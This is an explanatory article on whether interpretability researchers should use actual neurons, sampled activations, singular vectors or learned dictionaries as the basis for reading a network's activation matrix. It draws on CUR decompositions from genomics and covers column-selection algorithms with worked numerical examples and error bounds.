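# Using actual data columns, neurons or sampled activations as a basis for interpreting neural networks

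## What are the columns, rows and directions of an activation matrix?

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and produces a new list, and these intermediate numbers are the network's activations. If we run the network on many inputs and stack the lists from one layer, we get the activation matrix A, with one row for each input and one column for each position in the list.

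Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks work, look for parts of the activation matrix that they can study one at a time. They can use the matrix's own columns and rows, where a column can belong to a single neuron and a row is the activation the network produced on one input. They can also compute directions from the data, either with the singular value decomposition (SVD), whose directions generally mix all the neurons together, or with newer methods that train a "dictionary" of directions. Data analysts faced the same choice earlier with ordinary tables of measurements, and some argued for keeping actual columns and rows because a real measurement already means something. That argument needs further work before it applies to activations, because nobody decided in advance what a neuron should stand for.

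### Four inputs and three neurons

Suppose that a layer has three neurons and that the inputs are four short texts. With made-up numbers, the activation matrix could look like this:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the cat slept" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "a dog barked" | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| "x = 3" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Dear Sir" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column of the table lists one neuron's activations across the texts. Neuron 1 has the column (2, 1, 0, 0), so it is most active on the cat text, less active on the dog text and inactive on the other two. Each row lists the activations of the whole layer on one text, so the sampled activation for "a dog barked" is (1, 2, 0). This orientation is a convention, and some papers swap the rows and columns. In a language model there is usually one row per token (a word or a piece of a word) instead of one per text.

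### The singular value decomposition

The SVD writes any matrix as a product of three others:

A = UΣVᵀ

*The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (Zhang, 2015) constructs the factors U, Σ and V one direction at a time. Each neuron gets a weight, scaled so that the squares of the weights add up to one, and the weighted sums of the neurons on every input form a column. The first right singular vector, v₁, is the set of weights that makes this column as long as possible. The column's length is the first singular value, σ₁, and dividing the column by that length gives the first left singular vector, u₁. Each later round repeats the search among weights perpendicular to all the earlier right singular vectors, until the directions found account for the whole matrix. V collects the right singular vectors, which have one number per neuron, U collects the left ones, which have one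 number per input, and Σ holds the singular values on its diagonal.

For the small table, the first direction, v₁, is (0.71, 0.71, 0), an equal blend of neurons 1 and 2, with singular value σ₁ = 3. The second is (0, 0, 1), which is neuron 3 alone, with a singular value of 1.41. The third is (0.71, −0.71, 0), with a singular value of 1. It measures how much more a text excites neuron 1 than neuron 2, using a negative weight even though no number in the table is negative.

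Keeping the first k rounds and dropping the rest leaves a matrix of rank k, whose rows are all mixtures of only k vectors. No other matrix of that rank is closer to A, measured by the sum of squared differences over all entries. This result goes back to Eckart and Young in 1936. The rows of a rank-k matrix lie in some k-dimensional subspace, and the best approximation within a given subspace projects each row of A perpendicularly onto it. By Pythagoras, the squared size of A (the sum of its squared entries) is then the part the subspace captures plus the error, so the subspace that captures the most has the smallest error. By a theorem that Zhang credits to von Neumann, no k-dimensional subspace can capture more than σ₁² + … + σₖ², and the first k right singular vectors span one that captures exactly this much. The error is the sum of the remaining squares. In the example, the squares are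 9, 2 and 1, which add up to 12, the squared size of the table. Keeping one direction therefore leaves an error of 3, and keeping two leaves an error of 1.

Unlike the error, the singular vectors are not unique. Their signs are arbitrary, and when two singular values are equal, any rotation of the corresponding vectors works equally well. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the SVD of the table after subtracting each column's average.

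### Selected columns, selected rows, computed directions

Column subset selection puts k actual columns of A in a matrix C and approximates A by CX, where X holds the weights that rebuild every column from the chosen ones. If C contains the columns for neurons 1 and 3, the best approximation of neuron 2 is 0.8 times neuron 1. This gives (1.6, 0.8, 0, 0) instead of (1, 2, 0, 0), a squared error of 1.8.

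The same procedure works on rows. With the sampled activations for "the cat slept" and "x = 3", the dog sentence becomes 0.8 times the cat sentence, while "Dear Sir" is an exact copy of "x = 3". A CUR decomposition, A ≈ CUR, uses both sorts of unit at once: C holds columns, R holds rows, and a small matrix U links them (it has nothing to do with the U of the SVD). These are the errors for the best choice of each kind:

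| What the approximation keeps | Squared error, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Two singular directions | 1.00 |
| Two neurons (1 and 3) | 1.80 |
| Two sampled activations ("the cat slept", "x = 3") | 1.80 |
| Those two neurons and those two activations, as CUR | 2.16 |

The SVD was guaranteed to do at least as well as the other three approximations, because they also have rank two. The size of the gap depends on the particular numbers in this example. Picking the best columns from a large matrix is much harder than picking them from three, because the number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of columns.

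A column has one entry per input, so its counterpart in the SVD is a left singular vector. A row has one entry per neuron, so its counterpart is a right singular vector. Interpretability researchers nearly always use "direction" in a layer to mean a vector with one entry per neuron. A sampled activation is such a vector, and so is an atom, which is a single element of a learned dictionary. A neuron corresponds to the direction with a one in its own position and zeros elsewhere.

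### Where the matrices come from in a transformer

Much of the evidence about activations comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. For each token, a transformer carries along a list of numbers called the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write its update at layer i as

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

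where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of the attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The residual stream is thus a running sum of everything that earlier parts of the network have added.

Inside the MLP, a weight matrix turns the input into a longer list of numbers, and a nonlinear function acts on each number separately. In gated MLPs, such as those of the Llama 3 models, the network also multiplies the result, position by position, by a second list. The resulting numbers are the MLP's hidden activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. A last weight matrix, the down projection, maps the hidden activations to the MLP output, which has the same length as the residual stream. If H is the matrix of hidden activations and W is the down projection, the matrix of MLP outputs is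 HW, up to an added constant, so each of its columns is a weighted sum of neurons.

The choice among these matrices matters a good deal. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features often used the coordinates of the MLP output. They use the hidden activations before the down projection instead.

The reason involves what the field calls a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose we apply a random invertible transformation to a word embedding (the list of numbers a network uses to represent a word) and undo it in the weights that follow. The model still computes the same function, but every coordinate of the embedding now holds something different. Such a representation has no privileged basis, so it makes little sense to ask what its seventh coordinate means.

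When a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, rotating the activations before it and rotating them back afterward can change the result. For example, the common nonlinearity ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the activation (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the activation is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The architecture therefore treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions, which makes features of the input somewhat more likely to line up with those axes but doesn't guarantee it.

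On this account, the MLP's hidden activations have a privileged basis, while the residual stream and the MLP output do not. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found signs of one in the residual stream. They ran a 200-million-parameter model on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, producing a residual-stream matrix with 131,072 rows and 1,280 columns. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those columns contained extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each weight's update separately. A follow-up on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the effect disappears in a small model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent.

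### When a neuron stands for several things

Neuron 3 in the small table is active on a line of code and on the opening of a letter. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) stresses that the things must be unrelated, so a neuron that responds to many views of the same object would not count.

Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or a surname in a text, although the field has no agreed definition. If each feature has its own direction, a layer with n neurons can hold only n features at right angles to each other, but the number it can hold at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent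 more features than it has dimensions. The features then interfere, because one active feature looks like faint activity in others, but this does little harm when features are rarely active together.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is unclear how much of this generalises from toy networks to real ones.

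*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that superposition always produces polysemantic neurons, because there are more features than neurons, but that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. A layer may represent no more features than it has neurons but place them along rotated axes, so that each neuron partly represents several features. A suitable rotation would give each feature in that layer its own neuron, which no rotation can do under superposition.

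### Learned dictionaries

The SVD cannot recover all the features in superposition, because it never returns more directions than the matrix has columns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a key reason why the field moved from PCA and the SVD to sparse dictionary learning. A dictionary may contain many more directions, called atoms, than the layer has dimensions. The method approximates the activation matrix as A ≈ FD, where each row of D is an atom and each row of F contains the amount of each atom in one activation. Most entries of F have to be zero, because otherwise a large dictionary could reconstruct any activation in countless ways.

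A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns both parts. From an activation x it computes the code

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

and then adds up the atoms in the proportions that f gives. In the basic version, training minimises the squared difference between x and this reconstruction, plus a penalty on the size of the entries of f, which pushes most of them to zero.

A transcoder has nearly the same form, but it takes the input of an MLP and is trained to predict the MLP's output, again with few active features. It is in effect a wider and sparser substitute for the MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) defines transcoders this way and aims to trace how features in one layer drive features in a later one. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is the earlier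 feature's activation times a fixed number, and that number can be computed from the transcoders' weights without running the model. The dictionaries can be large, with 163,840 features in each transcoder in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

### Reproducing the matrix and understanding its parts

One goal for any of these units is to reproduce the activations with few of them. Squared error measures this directly. A more demanding check is to put the approximation back into the network and measure how much worse the network predicts text, which is how Dunefsky and colleagues judged the fidelity of their transcoders.

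A related test, ablation, measures what a unit contributes to the output. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset (0.75 for neuron 1 in the table). The rest of the network then runs as usual. Zero ablation is simpler, but it may put the network in states that it never reaches on real inputs. Researchers also use ablation to test a circuit, a small set of connected units thought to account for some behaviour. They ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour remains.

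The other aim is to have units that a person can understand. The usual evidence is a person's judgment of whether the inputs on which a unit is most active have anything in common. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE on the same layer of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, and shuffled them so that the rater did not know which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, though they call this measure an imperfect proxy.

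A direction that is easy to interpret may not account for much of the data, and vice versa. Neuron 3 reproduces its column of the small table perfectly, but nobody could say what it is for. The contrast between neurons 1 and 2 reads naturally as "more cat than dog", but it accounts for only 1 of the 12 units of squared size. Learned dictionaries have the same problem, because training rewards sparsity, and Sharkey and colleagues doubt that sparser means more interpretable. They consider a dictionary that gets ever larger and sparser. Its error keeps falling until it has one atom for every data point, and it is then a copy of the activation matrix.

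## Why prefer an actual column to a singular vector?

Much of the case for using actual columns and rows comes from genetics, where researchers want to know which genes matter. A DNA microarray measures the activity (expression) of thousands of genes in one sample. In a table with one row per sample and one column per gene, each right singular vector gives a weight to every gene, so a biologist has to read thousands of weights to work out what the vector represents.

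In 2002, Kuruvilla, Park and Schreiber called singular vectors "completely artificial" because they do not correspond to any actual expression profile. They accepted the SVD as a way to compress data, and used it to estimate how many vectors a set of yeast experiments needed. But they wanted to rebuild each experiment from a few other experiments, which means using actual rows, since each experiment is one sample.

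An actual row is easier to interpret because it comes with a record of how the cells were treated. Kuruvilla and colleagues used these records, for example, to study the drug rapamycin. Two unrelated yeast profiles are usually close to perpendicular, but the profile of rapamycin-treated yeast made angles of only 44 and 47 degrees with two profiles from yeast that had lost its good sources of carbon or nitrogen. Kuruvilla and colleagues inferred that the proteins rapamycin acts on regulate the cell's response to nutrient quality. Ideally, they thought, every profile in the basis would come from a drug that affects a single signalling pathway, so that a new profile could be broken down into the pathways behind it.

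Mahoney and Drineas extended the complaint to columns and in 2009 proposed CUR decompositions as the remedy. As *CUR Decompositions, Approximations, and Perturbations* (2019) summarises it, the idea is to choose the most representative columns and rows instead of moving the data into PCA's coordinates. Their best-known illustration, which *CUR Matrix Approximation through Convex* (2025) repeats, is a singular vector from a table about people:

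½ age − (1/√2) height + ½ income

Mahoney and Drineas call this vector "not particularly informative or meaningful". Suppose each column records standard deviations above or below the average. Someone two standard deviations older than average, with average height and income, scores 1. Someone of average age and income who is 1.41 standard deviations shorter than average also scores 1. We can't tell from the score whether a person is old or short, and there is no everyday word for what the two have in common.

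### Two clouds and three kinds of tumour

One example in the 2009 paper uses synthetic data. Each row is a point in a plane and comes from one of two clouds, each stretched along its own axis. The singular vectors match neither axis, because they must be perpendicular to each other and the clouds' axes need not be. If two equally large clouds lie at 30 and 60 degrees, the first singular vector points at 45 degrees and the second at 135 degrees, a direction in which the data hardly spread. A typical row from either cloud would point roughly along that cloud's axis.

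Another example uses real measurements of the expression of 5,520 genes in 31 soft-tissue tumours of three types (gastrointestinal stromal tumours, leiomyosarcomas and synovial sarcomas). In *rCUR*, Bodor, Csabai and colleagues (2012) reran an earlier analysis of these data with a software package they had written for CUR. They scored each gene by its leverage, which measures how much the gene contributes to the leading singular vectors, and kept the 27 highest-scoring genes. They then ran PCA once on all the genes and once on the 27, and plotted the tumours along the first two components. The three types separated about as well with 27 genes as with all 5,520.

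Selecting 27 genes has a practical advantage over using a singular vector, whether or not anyone understands the genes. Researchers had collected the tumour data partly to find new diagnostic markers, and a marker has to be something a laboratory can measure. To place a new patient along a singular vector, the laboratory would have to measure all 5,520 genes and compute their weighted sum. With the selected genes it needs only 27 measurements, and Bodor and colleagues suggest that such selections could lead to much cheaper diagnostic chips.

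Mahoney (2010), in *Algorithmic and Statistical Perspectives on Large-Scale Data Analysis*, considers the same task for single-nucleotide polymorphisms, positions in DNA where people commonly differ. Each selected column is a position that a laboratory can test directly in other people.

### The argument as three premises

Put as an explicit argument, the case for actual columns runs as follows:

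1. Each column meant something before anyone analysed the table.
2. A weighted mixture of columns usually has no comparable meaning.
3. A few well-chosen columns reproduce the table almost as well as the same number of singular vectors.

If all three hold, an analyst who switches from singular vectors to columns gets a more meaningful basis and loses little accuracy. The same argument applies to rows, with "experiment" or "patient" in place of "gene".

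### How much do a few columns lose?

The SVD gives the smallest error of any approximation of the same rank, so actual columns can at best match it. Supporters of CUR argue that components people can read are worth a somewhat larger error, and some selection algorithms have proven limits on how much larger it can be.

In practice, the accuracy lost by using actual columns instead of singular vectors depends on how redundant the table is. Kuruvilla and colleagues examined 300 yeast profiles from gene deletions and drug treatments, and more than 170 from environmental stresses. In both sets the singular values fell off quickly, so a few directions captured most of the data. Small sets of actual profiles could also span the remaining profiles.

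Bodor and colleagues tried a harder case, with 5,372 human samples from 369 cell types, tissues, diseases and cell lines, which many laboratories had collected for different purposes. They cut 22,283 expression measurements to 250 and found the same broad trends in the leading components. They also measured how well the groups were separated by taking the median distance between samples in each pair of groups, one sample from each group, and summing these medians. For most settings the selected genes scored slightly higher than the full set, with the best result at around 150 genes.

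These results only partly support the premise. In the tumour example, Bodor and colleagues judged the separation by eye. Their numerical measure doesn't compare the distance between groups with the spread inside each group, so genes whose values vary widely can raise it without making the groups easier to tell apart. Both tests also check only whether known groups stay separate, while the premise claims more than that. A set of genes could separate three tumour types very well and still carry little information about the other 5,493 genes.

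The axes of their plots were still principal components, but of 27 genes instead of thousands. An analyst can therefore use both columns and mixtures, by selecting columns first and then running PCA on them. Boutsidis, Mahoney and Drineas (2008) study this combination as a way to choose features for PCA without labels.

### A column may stand for a whole group

When several columns rise and fall together, any one of them can represent the others, and the choice between them may be close to arbitrary. In the small table in the previous section, neurons 1 and 3 reproduced the data with a squared error of 1.8, and neurons 2 and 3 give the same error. An analyst who reported only the first pair could wrongly suggest that neuron 1 mattered more than neuron 2.

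Kuruvilla and colleagues ran into this problem with the yeast profiles. They tried various selection algorithms and found many small subsets that spanned the data about equally well. They took this as a sign that the cell probably has a small number of basic responses, but the selection couldn't show which experiments were the basic ones.

A single column is also noisier than the first singular vector. Suppose 100 genes follow one regulator (a protein that turns genes up or down), and each measurement adds independent noise as large as the signal. The first singular vector averages the 100 genes, which cancels most of the noise. It leaves about 50% of the table's squared size unexplained, while the best approximation from any one gene leaves about 74% unexplained.

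An analyst can partly address this problem by reading from X, in A ≈ CX, which genes a selected gene represents, and reporting them together. Better selection rules also help to avoid duplicates. Bodor and colleagues include one that favours columns roughly perpendicular to those already selected, and they found it very promising for highly correlated data. Neither remedy removes the noise or shows that the selected gene causes anything, so for a biologist who wants to know which gene drives a tumour, a selected column is only a candidate to test.

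### Some mixtures are real

The premise that mixtures lack meaning is the weakest of the three as it stands. A regulator changes the expression of many genes at once, so its effect is a pattern across genes that no single column contains. In *Processing and modeling genome-wide expression data using singular value decomposition*, Alter, Brown and Botstein (2001) reported singular vectors they could associate with such regulators, or with samples in which the regulators were overactive or underactive. Lukk and colleagues, who assembled the large human dataset, also read its first principal component as a "hematopoietic" axis, related to blood-forming tissue, and its second as a "malignancy" axis.

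Defenders of columns can answer that these interpretations relied on information from outside the SVD. Lukk and colleagues knew which samples were tumours and which came from blood, and could see where the samples fell along each axis. Without those labels, the malignancy axis would have been a list of 22,283 weights. There is also no general reason for real causes to be perpendicular, as singular vectors must be, and the example with two clouds shows what happens when they aren't.

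Some singular vectors could not be real measurements. Imaging mass spectrometry records a spectrum of molecular masses at every pixel of a sample, so each row of the data matrix is one pixel's spectrum and each column is an image of where one mass occurs. The entries are counts, which cannot be negative, but a singular vector can have negative entries. *Unsupervised machine learning for exploratory data analysis in imaging mass spectrometry* describes CUR as easier to interpret here because its components are spectra and images that the instrument recorded.

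A mixture of columns, such as a singular vector, can have a meaning, but someone has to find and check it, whereas a measured column has a meaning from the start. Columns therefore still have an advantage when the analyst has no labels to check a mixture against. When a known cause acts on many columns together, the mixture may well be the better description.

### What the linking matrix hides

Another objection concerns the matrix U in A ≈ CUR. C and R contain real data, but U does not, and it decides how they combine. One common choice is

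U = C⁺AR⁺

where the superscript marks the pseudoinverse, which gives the best least-squares weights. In the small table, with neurons 1 and 3 and the sampled activations for "the cat slept" and "x = 3", this gives

| | "the cat slept" | "x = 3" |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 |

This U is easy to read because the two selected neurons are unrelated. In general, most entries of U are nonzero, and each depends on all of A.

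The problem is worst when the selected columns are similar. For example, rebuilding the column (0, 1) from the columns (1, 1) and (1, 1.1) takes −10 times the first plus 10 times the second. Even if both columns have clear names, this combination is at least as hard to interpret as the one of age, height and income. Using A ≈ CX, which leaves out the rows, doesn't help, because the same weights then appear in X.

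An analyst who only wants to pick out informative genes or patients can read C and R and ignore U. This supports the usual argument that U is small and nobody needs to interpret it. The argument is less convincing if the purpose is to explain why a particular entry of the table has the value it has, because that explanation has to include the weights in U. The components in CUR are actual columns and rows rather than mixtures, but the weights still mix them to produce each entry.

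### Sparse PCA

Sparse PCA is a compromise that still mixes columns, but only a few of them. Like the SVD, it looks for a unit vector v that makes Av as long as possible, but it allows v to have at most s nonzero weights. The result is the ordinary first singular vector when s equals the number of columns, and the longest single column when s is 1. Checking every set of columns takes too long for a large table, so many versions instead limit the sum of the absolute weights, which also pushes most weights to zero.

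Short mixtures work well for groups of correlated columns. In the example with 100 genes and one regulator, averaging five genes leaves about 57% unexplained, compared with 74% for one gene and 50% for all 100. A biologist can look up the five genes, which identify the group better than one gene does.

Sparse components can still involve many columns in total, because each component has its own list. Ten components with five genes each may involve 50 different genes, while column selection uses one list for the whole table. Bodor and colleagues, citing work by Bien and colleagues on CUR and sparse optimisation, note that the two approaches are related. For example, an analyst can approximate A by AB and penalise B so that most of its rows become zero. The selected columns of A are those that match the nonzero rows of B.

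Brevity doesn't guarantee meaning, though. The vector of age, height and income has only three terms, and sparse PCA could return it unchanged.

### Where the names come from

The remaining premise is that columns have a meaning before the analysis. This holds for age because somebody asked people their ages and recorded the answers. It also holds for a gene, because the makers of the microarray designed each probe to detect a particular sequence before anyone used it to measure a tumour sample.

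Even these names are imperfect, because a probe's reading doesn't always track the expression of its gene, as Bodor and colleagues point out. Statisticians have long used leverage scores to find outliers and errors, so selecting columns with high leverage could also pick up a faulty probe. But because the name refers to a gene that exists outside the table, another laboratory can measure that gene by a different method and find the mistake.

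CUR does not make the columns it selects any easier to interpret. Bodor and colleagues call its components interpretable only to the extent that the original data are, and a neuron, unlike a gene, is identified only by its position in a list. Their software accepts a table without column names, numbers the columns and runs as before. It would have selected the same 27 columns from the tumour data without the gene names, but a biologist given only the column numbers would not have known which genes to look up.

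## How are columns chosen, and how much accuracy is lost?

Selection methods never look at the columns' names. They work only with the numbers in the table, and they all address some version of the column subset selection problem. Given a matrix A with m rows and n columns, the task is to pick k columns, put them in a matrix C, and make

‖A − CC⁺A‖

as small as possible. C⁺ is again the pseudoinverse, so CC⁺A is the best reconstruction of A from the selected columns. The double bars usually stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Some results use the spectral norm instead. It equals the largest singular value, so it measures the error only in the direction where it is worst.

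A table with two inputs and three neurons is small enough to solve by hand:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose we keep only one neuron. The squared size of the table is 4. If we keep neuron 3, the best weights are ½, ½ and 1, so neurons 1 and 2 both become (½, ½). Each has a squared error of ½, for a total of 1. If we keep neuron 1, neuron 2 becomes (0, 0) and neuron 3 becomes (1, 0), for a total squared error of 2. Keeping neuron 2 also gives an error of 2. The squared singular values of the table are 3 and 1, so the best mixture, which the SVD finds, leaves an error of 1, the same as keeping neuron 3 here.

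### Why not try every set?

With 1,000 columns and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets. Checking them all at a billion per second would take more than eight million years.

There is probably no fast way to find the best set of columns for every matrix. *Adaptive randomized pivoting for column subset selection, DEIM, and low-rank approximation* (Cortinovis and Kressner, 2024) describes the problem as NP-complete, which means that a fast general method would also solve a large class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof is fairly recent. *Perspectives on CUR Decompositions* (Hamm and Huang, 2019) credits it to Shitov but still calls it "purported", and also cites a 2014 result by Çivril that depends on an unproven conjecture in complexity theory. These results concern the worst case, and many real matrices may be easier. Still, practical methods look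 for a good set of columns and don't try to prove that it is the best one.

### Sampling by leverage

The leverage score of column j adds up the squares of its entries in the top k right singular vectors:

ℓⱼ = v₁(j)² + … + vₖ(j)²

Dong, Björck and Rao (2017), in *CUR factorization and leverage scores*, explain the idea by writing column j as a sum of the left singular vectors, each multiplied by its singular value and by vᵢ(j). The entries vᵢ(j) therefore indicate how much each leading direction contributes to the column. In the three-neuron table, v₁ is (1, 1, 2)/√6, so for k = 1 the leverage scores are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

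The scores always add up to k, so dividing them by k turns them into probabilities. One random draw from the table with these probabilities picks neuron 3 two-thirds of the time and gives an average squared error of 4/3, compared with 5/3 if every neuron were equally likely. The algorithm that Dong and colleagues describe includes each column independently, with probability cℓⱼ/k, capped at 1. The analyst sets c, but the number of columns varies from run to run and is at most c on average. Nearly all the computation goes into finding the singular vectors, which takes on the order of mnk operations.

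*Relative-Error CUR Matrix Decompositions* (Drineas, Mahoney and Muthukrishnan, 2007) introduced leverage-score sampling as an improvement on an older rule, which draws columns in proportion to their squared length. The older rule can easily miss a short column that points in a different direction from the others. Suppose ten neurons have identical columns of length 1, and an eleventh has a perpendicular column of length ½. The older rule draws the eleventh neuron only 2.4% of the time. For k = 2, its leverage score is 1, the highest possible, and all the scores sum to 2, so leverage-score sampling draws it half the time.

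Leverage scores also depend on k. In the three-neuron table, neuron 3 scores four times as high as the others for k = 1, but for k = 2 all three neurons score 2/3. If k equals the number of columns, every column scores 1, so the scores give no basis for choosing among them.

Some analysts keep the columns with the highest scores instead of drawing at random, as Bodor and colleagues did with their 27 genes. This can work badly when columns are duplicated. Suppose ten neurons share one column, five others share a second column perpendicular to it, and all the columns have length 1. One neuron from each group would reproduce the whole table. For k = 2, however, each neuron in the larger group scores 1/10 and each in the smaller group scores 1/5. The two highest-scoring columns are therefore identical, and keeping only those leaves a squared error of 10 out of 15. Two independent random draws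 do somewhat better, but half the time both come from the same group.

Cortinovis and Kressner's method, adaptive randomized pivoting, avoids this by updating the scores after every draw. If we write the top k right singular vectors side by side, each neuron has a row of k numbers, and its leverage score is the squared length of that row. After drawing a neuron, the method subtracts from every row its projection onto the drawn neuron's row and recomputes the lengths. Any copy of the drawn neuron now has a score of zero. With the groups of ten and five, the method always takes one neuron from each. Once the singular vectors are available, the updates need only about nk² operations and don't use A.

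### Pivoted QR and the interpolative decomposition

Pivoted QR takes the longest column, subtracts from every other column its projection onto that one, then picks the column with the longest remainder, and repeats this until it has k columns. It needs no random draws or singular vectors, and it tends to pick columns that are large and unlike the ones already chosen. In the three-neuron table it starts with neuron 3, whose squared length is 2. The remainders of neurons 1 and 2 are then (½, −½) and (−½, ½), which are equally long, so either could come next. Choosing k columns takes on the order of mnk operations, about as many as finding the top k singular vectors.

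The same calculation also yields the weights. Pivoted QR writes AP = QR, where P reorders the columns so that the selected ones come first, Q has perpendicular columns of length 1, and R is upper triangular (R here is not the matrix of rows in CUR). If Q₁ holds the first k columns of Q, and R₁₁ and R₁₂ are the left and right parts of the first k rows of R, then C = Q₁R₁₁ and

AP ≈ Q₁[R₁₁ R₁₂] = C[I T], with T = R₁₁⁻¹R₁₂

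This is an interpolative decomposition. The identity matrix I leaves each selected column unchanged, and T holds the weights that rebuild the other columns from the selected ones. With neuron 3 selected, R₁₁ is √2 and R₁₂ is (1/√2, 1/√2), so T is (½, ½), as in the calculation by hand.

An interpolative decomposition also has to keep the weights small. Stoll's *A literature survey of matrix methods for data science* (2019) requires that none exceed 1 in absolute value, while Drineas and colleagues mention a looser limit of 2. Such a limit partly answers the objection that the weights can be as hard to interpret as a singular vector. In the previous section, rebuilding (0, 1) from (1, 1) and (1, 1.1) took weights of −10 and 10. Pivoted QR would select (1, 1.1) and (0, 1) from these three columns, and rebuilding (1, 1) then takes weights of 1 and −0.1.

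Plain pivoted QR usually produces small weights but doesn't guarantee them. Gu and Eisenstat's strong rank-revealing QR, which Drineas and colleagues describe, refines this method to ensure that the smallest singular value of C is not much smaller than the k-th singular value of A, so the selected columns can't be close to redundant. It takes up to about mn² operations, roughly as many as a full SVD.

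### DEIM

The discrete empirical interpolation method (DEIM) comes from the simulation of physical systems. Sorensen and Embree (2014), in *A DEIM Induced CUR Factorization*, adapted it to choose columns and rows. To choose columns, it goes through the right singular vectors in order of importance and takes one column for each:

1. Take the column with the largest entry in v₁, ignoring signs.
2. Subtract from v₂ the multiple of v₁ that makes the entry for the selected column zero, and take the column with the largest remaining entry.
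3. For each later singular vector, subtract the combination of earlier ones that makes the entries for all the selected columns zero, and again take the largest remaining entry.

The subtraction ensures that DEIM never selects the same column twice. In the three-neuron table, DEIM picks neuron 3 first because v₁ has its largest entry there. The second singular vector, v₂ = (1, −1, 0)/√2, is already zero at neuron 3, so nothing needs subtracting, and neurons 1 and 2 tie for the second pick. With the groups of ten and five copies, v₁ is nonzero only on the larger group and v₂ only on the smaller, so DEIM takes one neuron from each.

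DEIM is deterministic and requires little computation beyond the SVD. Sorensen and Embree point out that it processes the singular vectors one at a time, from most to least significant, while a leverage score weights all k equally. They also acknowledge that if several entries are almost equally large, DEIM takes only one of them and may never return to the others.

### Greedy selection

Cortinovis and Kressner describe pivoted QR as a greedy method, because it takes the longest remainder at each step and never reconsiders. Another greedy rule takes whichever column reduces the total error the most. If E is the part of A that the selected columns can't yet explain, and eⱼ is its j-th column, then adding column j lowers the squared error by

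‖Eᵀeⱼ‖² / ‖eⱼ‖²

At the start, E equals A. In the three-neuron table, neuron 3 lowers the squared error by 6/2 = 3 and each of the others lowers it by 2, so this rule also picks neuron 3.

The two greedy rules can disagree. Suppose ten neurons have identical columns of length 1 and an eleventh has a perpendicular column of length 2. Pivoted QR chooses the eleventh because it is the longest, which leaves a squared error of 10. The error-based rule chooses one of the ten copies, which leaves a squared error of 4, the same as the SVD. The error-based rule tends to choose columns that resemble many others, while pivoted QR may start with a neuron that is large but unrelated to the rest.

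The error-based rule requires the inner product of every pair of columns, which takes about mn² operations, plus about n² for each selected column. It is deterministic except for ties. Like pivoted QR, it can keep an early column that turns out to be a poor choice once later columns are added.

### From selected columns to CUR

To build a CUR decomposition, we select columns from A, select rows by applying the same method to Aᵀ, and compute the linking matrix U. We commonly compute U either by inverting the block of A where the selected rows and columns cross, or by using U = C⁺AR⁺, as in the previous section.

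With neuron 3 as the column and input 1 as the row, the two cross at the single entry 1, so the first formula gives U = 1. CUR then reproduces neuron 3 and input 1 exactly, but its squared error on the whole table is 2. The second formula gives U = 0.75, which reproduces neither exactly but lowers the squared error to 1.75. Hamm and Huang state that C⁺AR⁺ always gives the smallest possible Frobenius error for a given C and R, and show with a 2-by-2 example that it may not give the smallest spectral-norm error. They also prove that if C, R and A all have the same rank, both formulas reproduce A exactly.

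Inverting the block uses only k² entries of A, while C⁺AR⁺ uses the whole matrix. Sorensen and Embree found that the inverse usually gave a very good approximation too, though they preferred C⁺AR⁺ for its better theoretical properties.

A two-sided interpolative decomposition, A ≈ WA(I, J)X, keeps actual entries of A only in the small middle block, where I and J list the selected rows and columns. The outer matrices W and X contain weights, so, as Stoll points out, they generally don't inherit properties of the data such as having no negative entries. CUR keeps whole columns and rows of A, so it is usually the better choice for someone who wants to look at them.

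### What the error bounds promise

The error bounds compare each method with the SVD, and the table gives the largest possible error as a multiple of the SVD's:

| Method | Columns kept | Largest error, relative to the SVD of rank k | When the bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best set of columns | k | √(k + 1) | Always |
| Adaptive randomized pivoting | k | √(k + 1) | On average |
| Leverage-score sampling | On the order of k log k / ε² | 1 + ε | With high probability |
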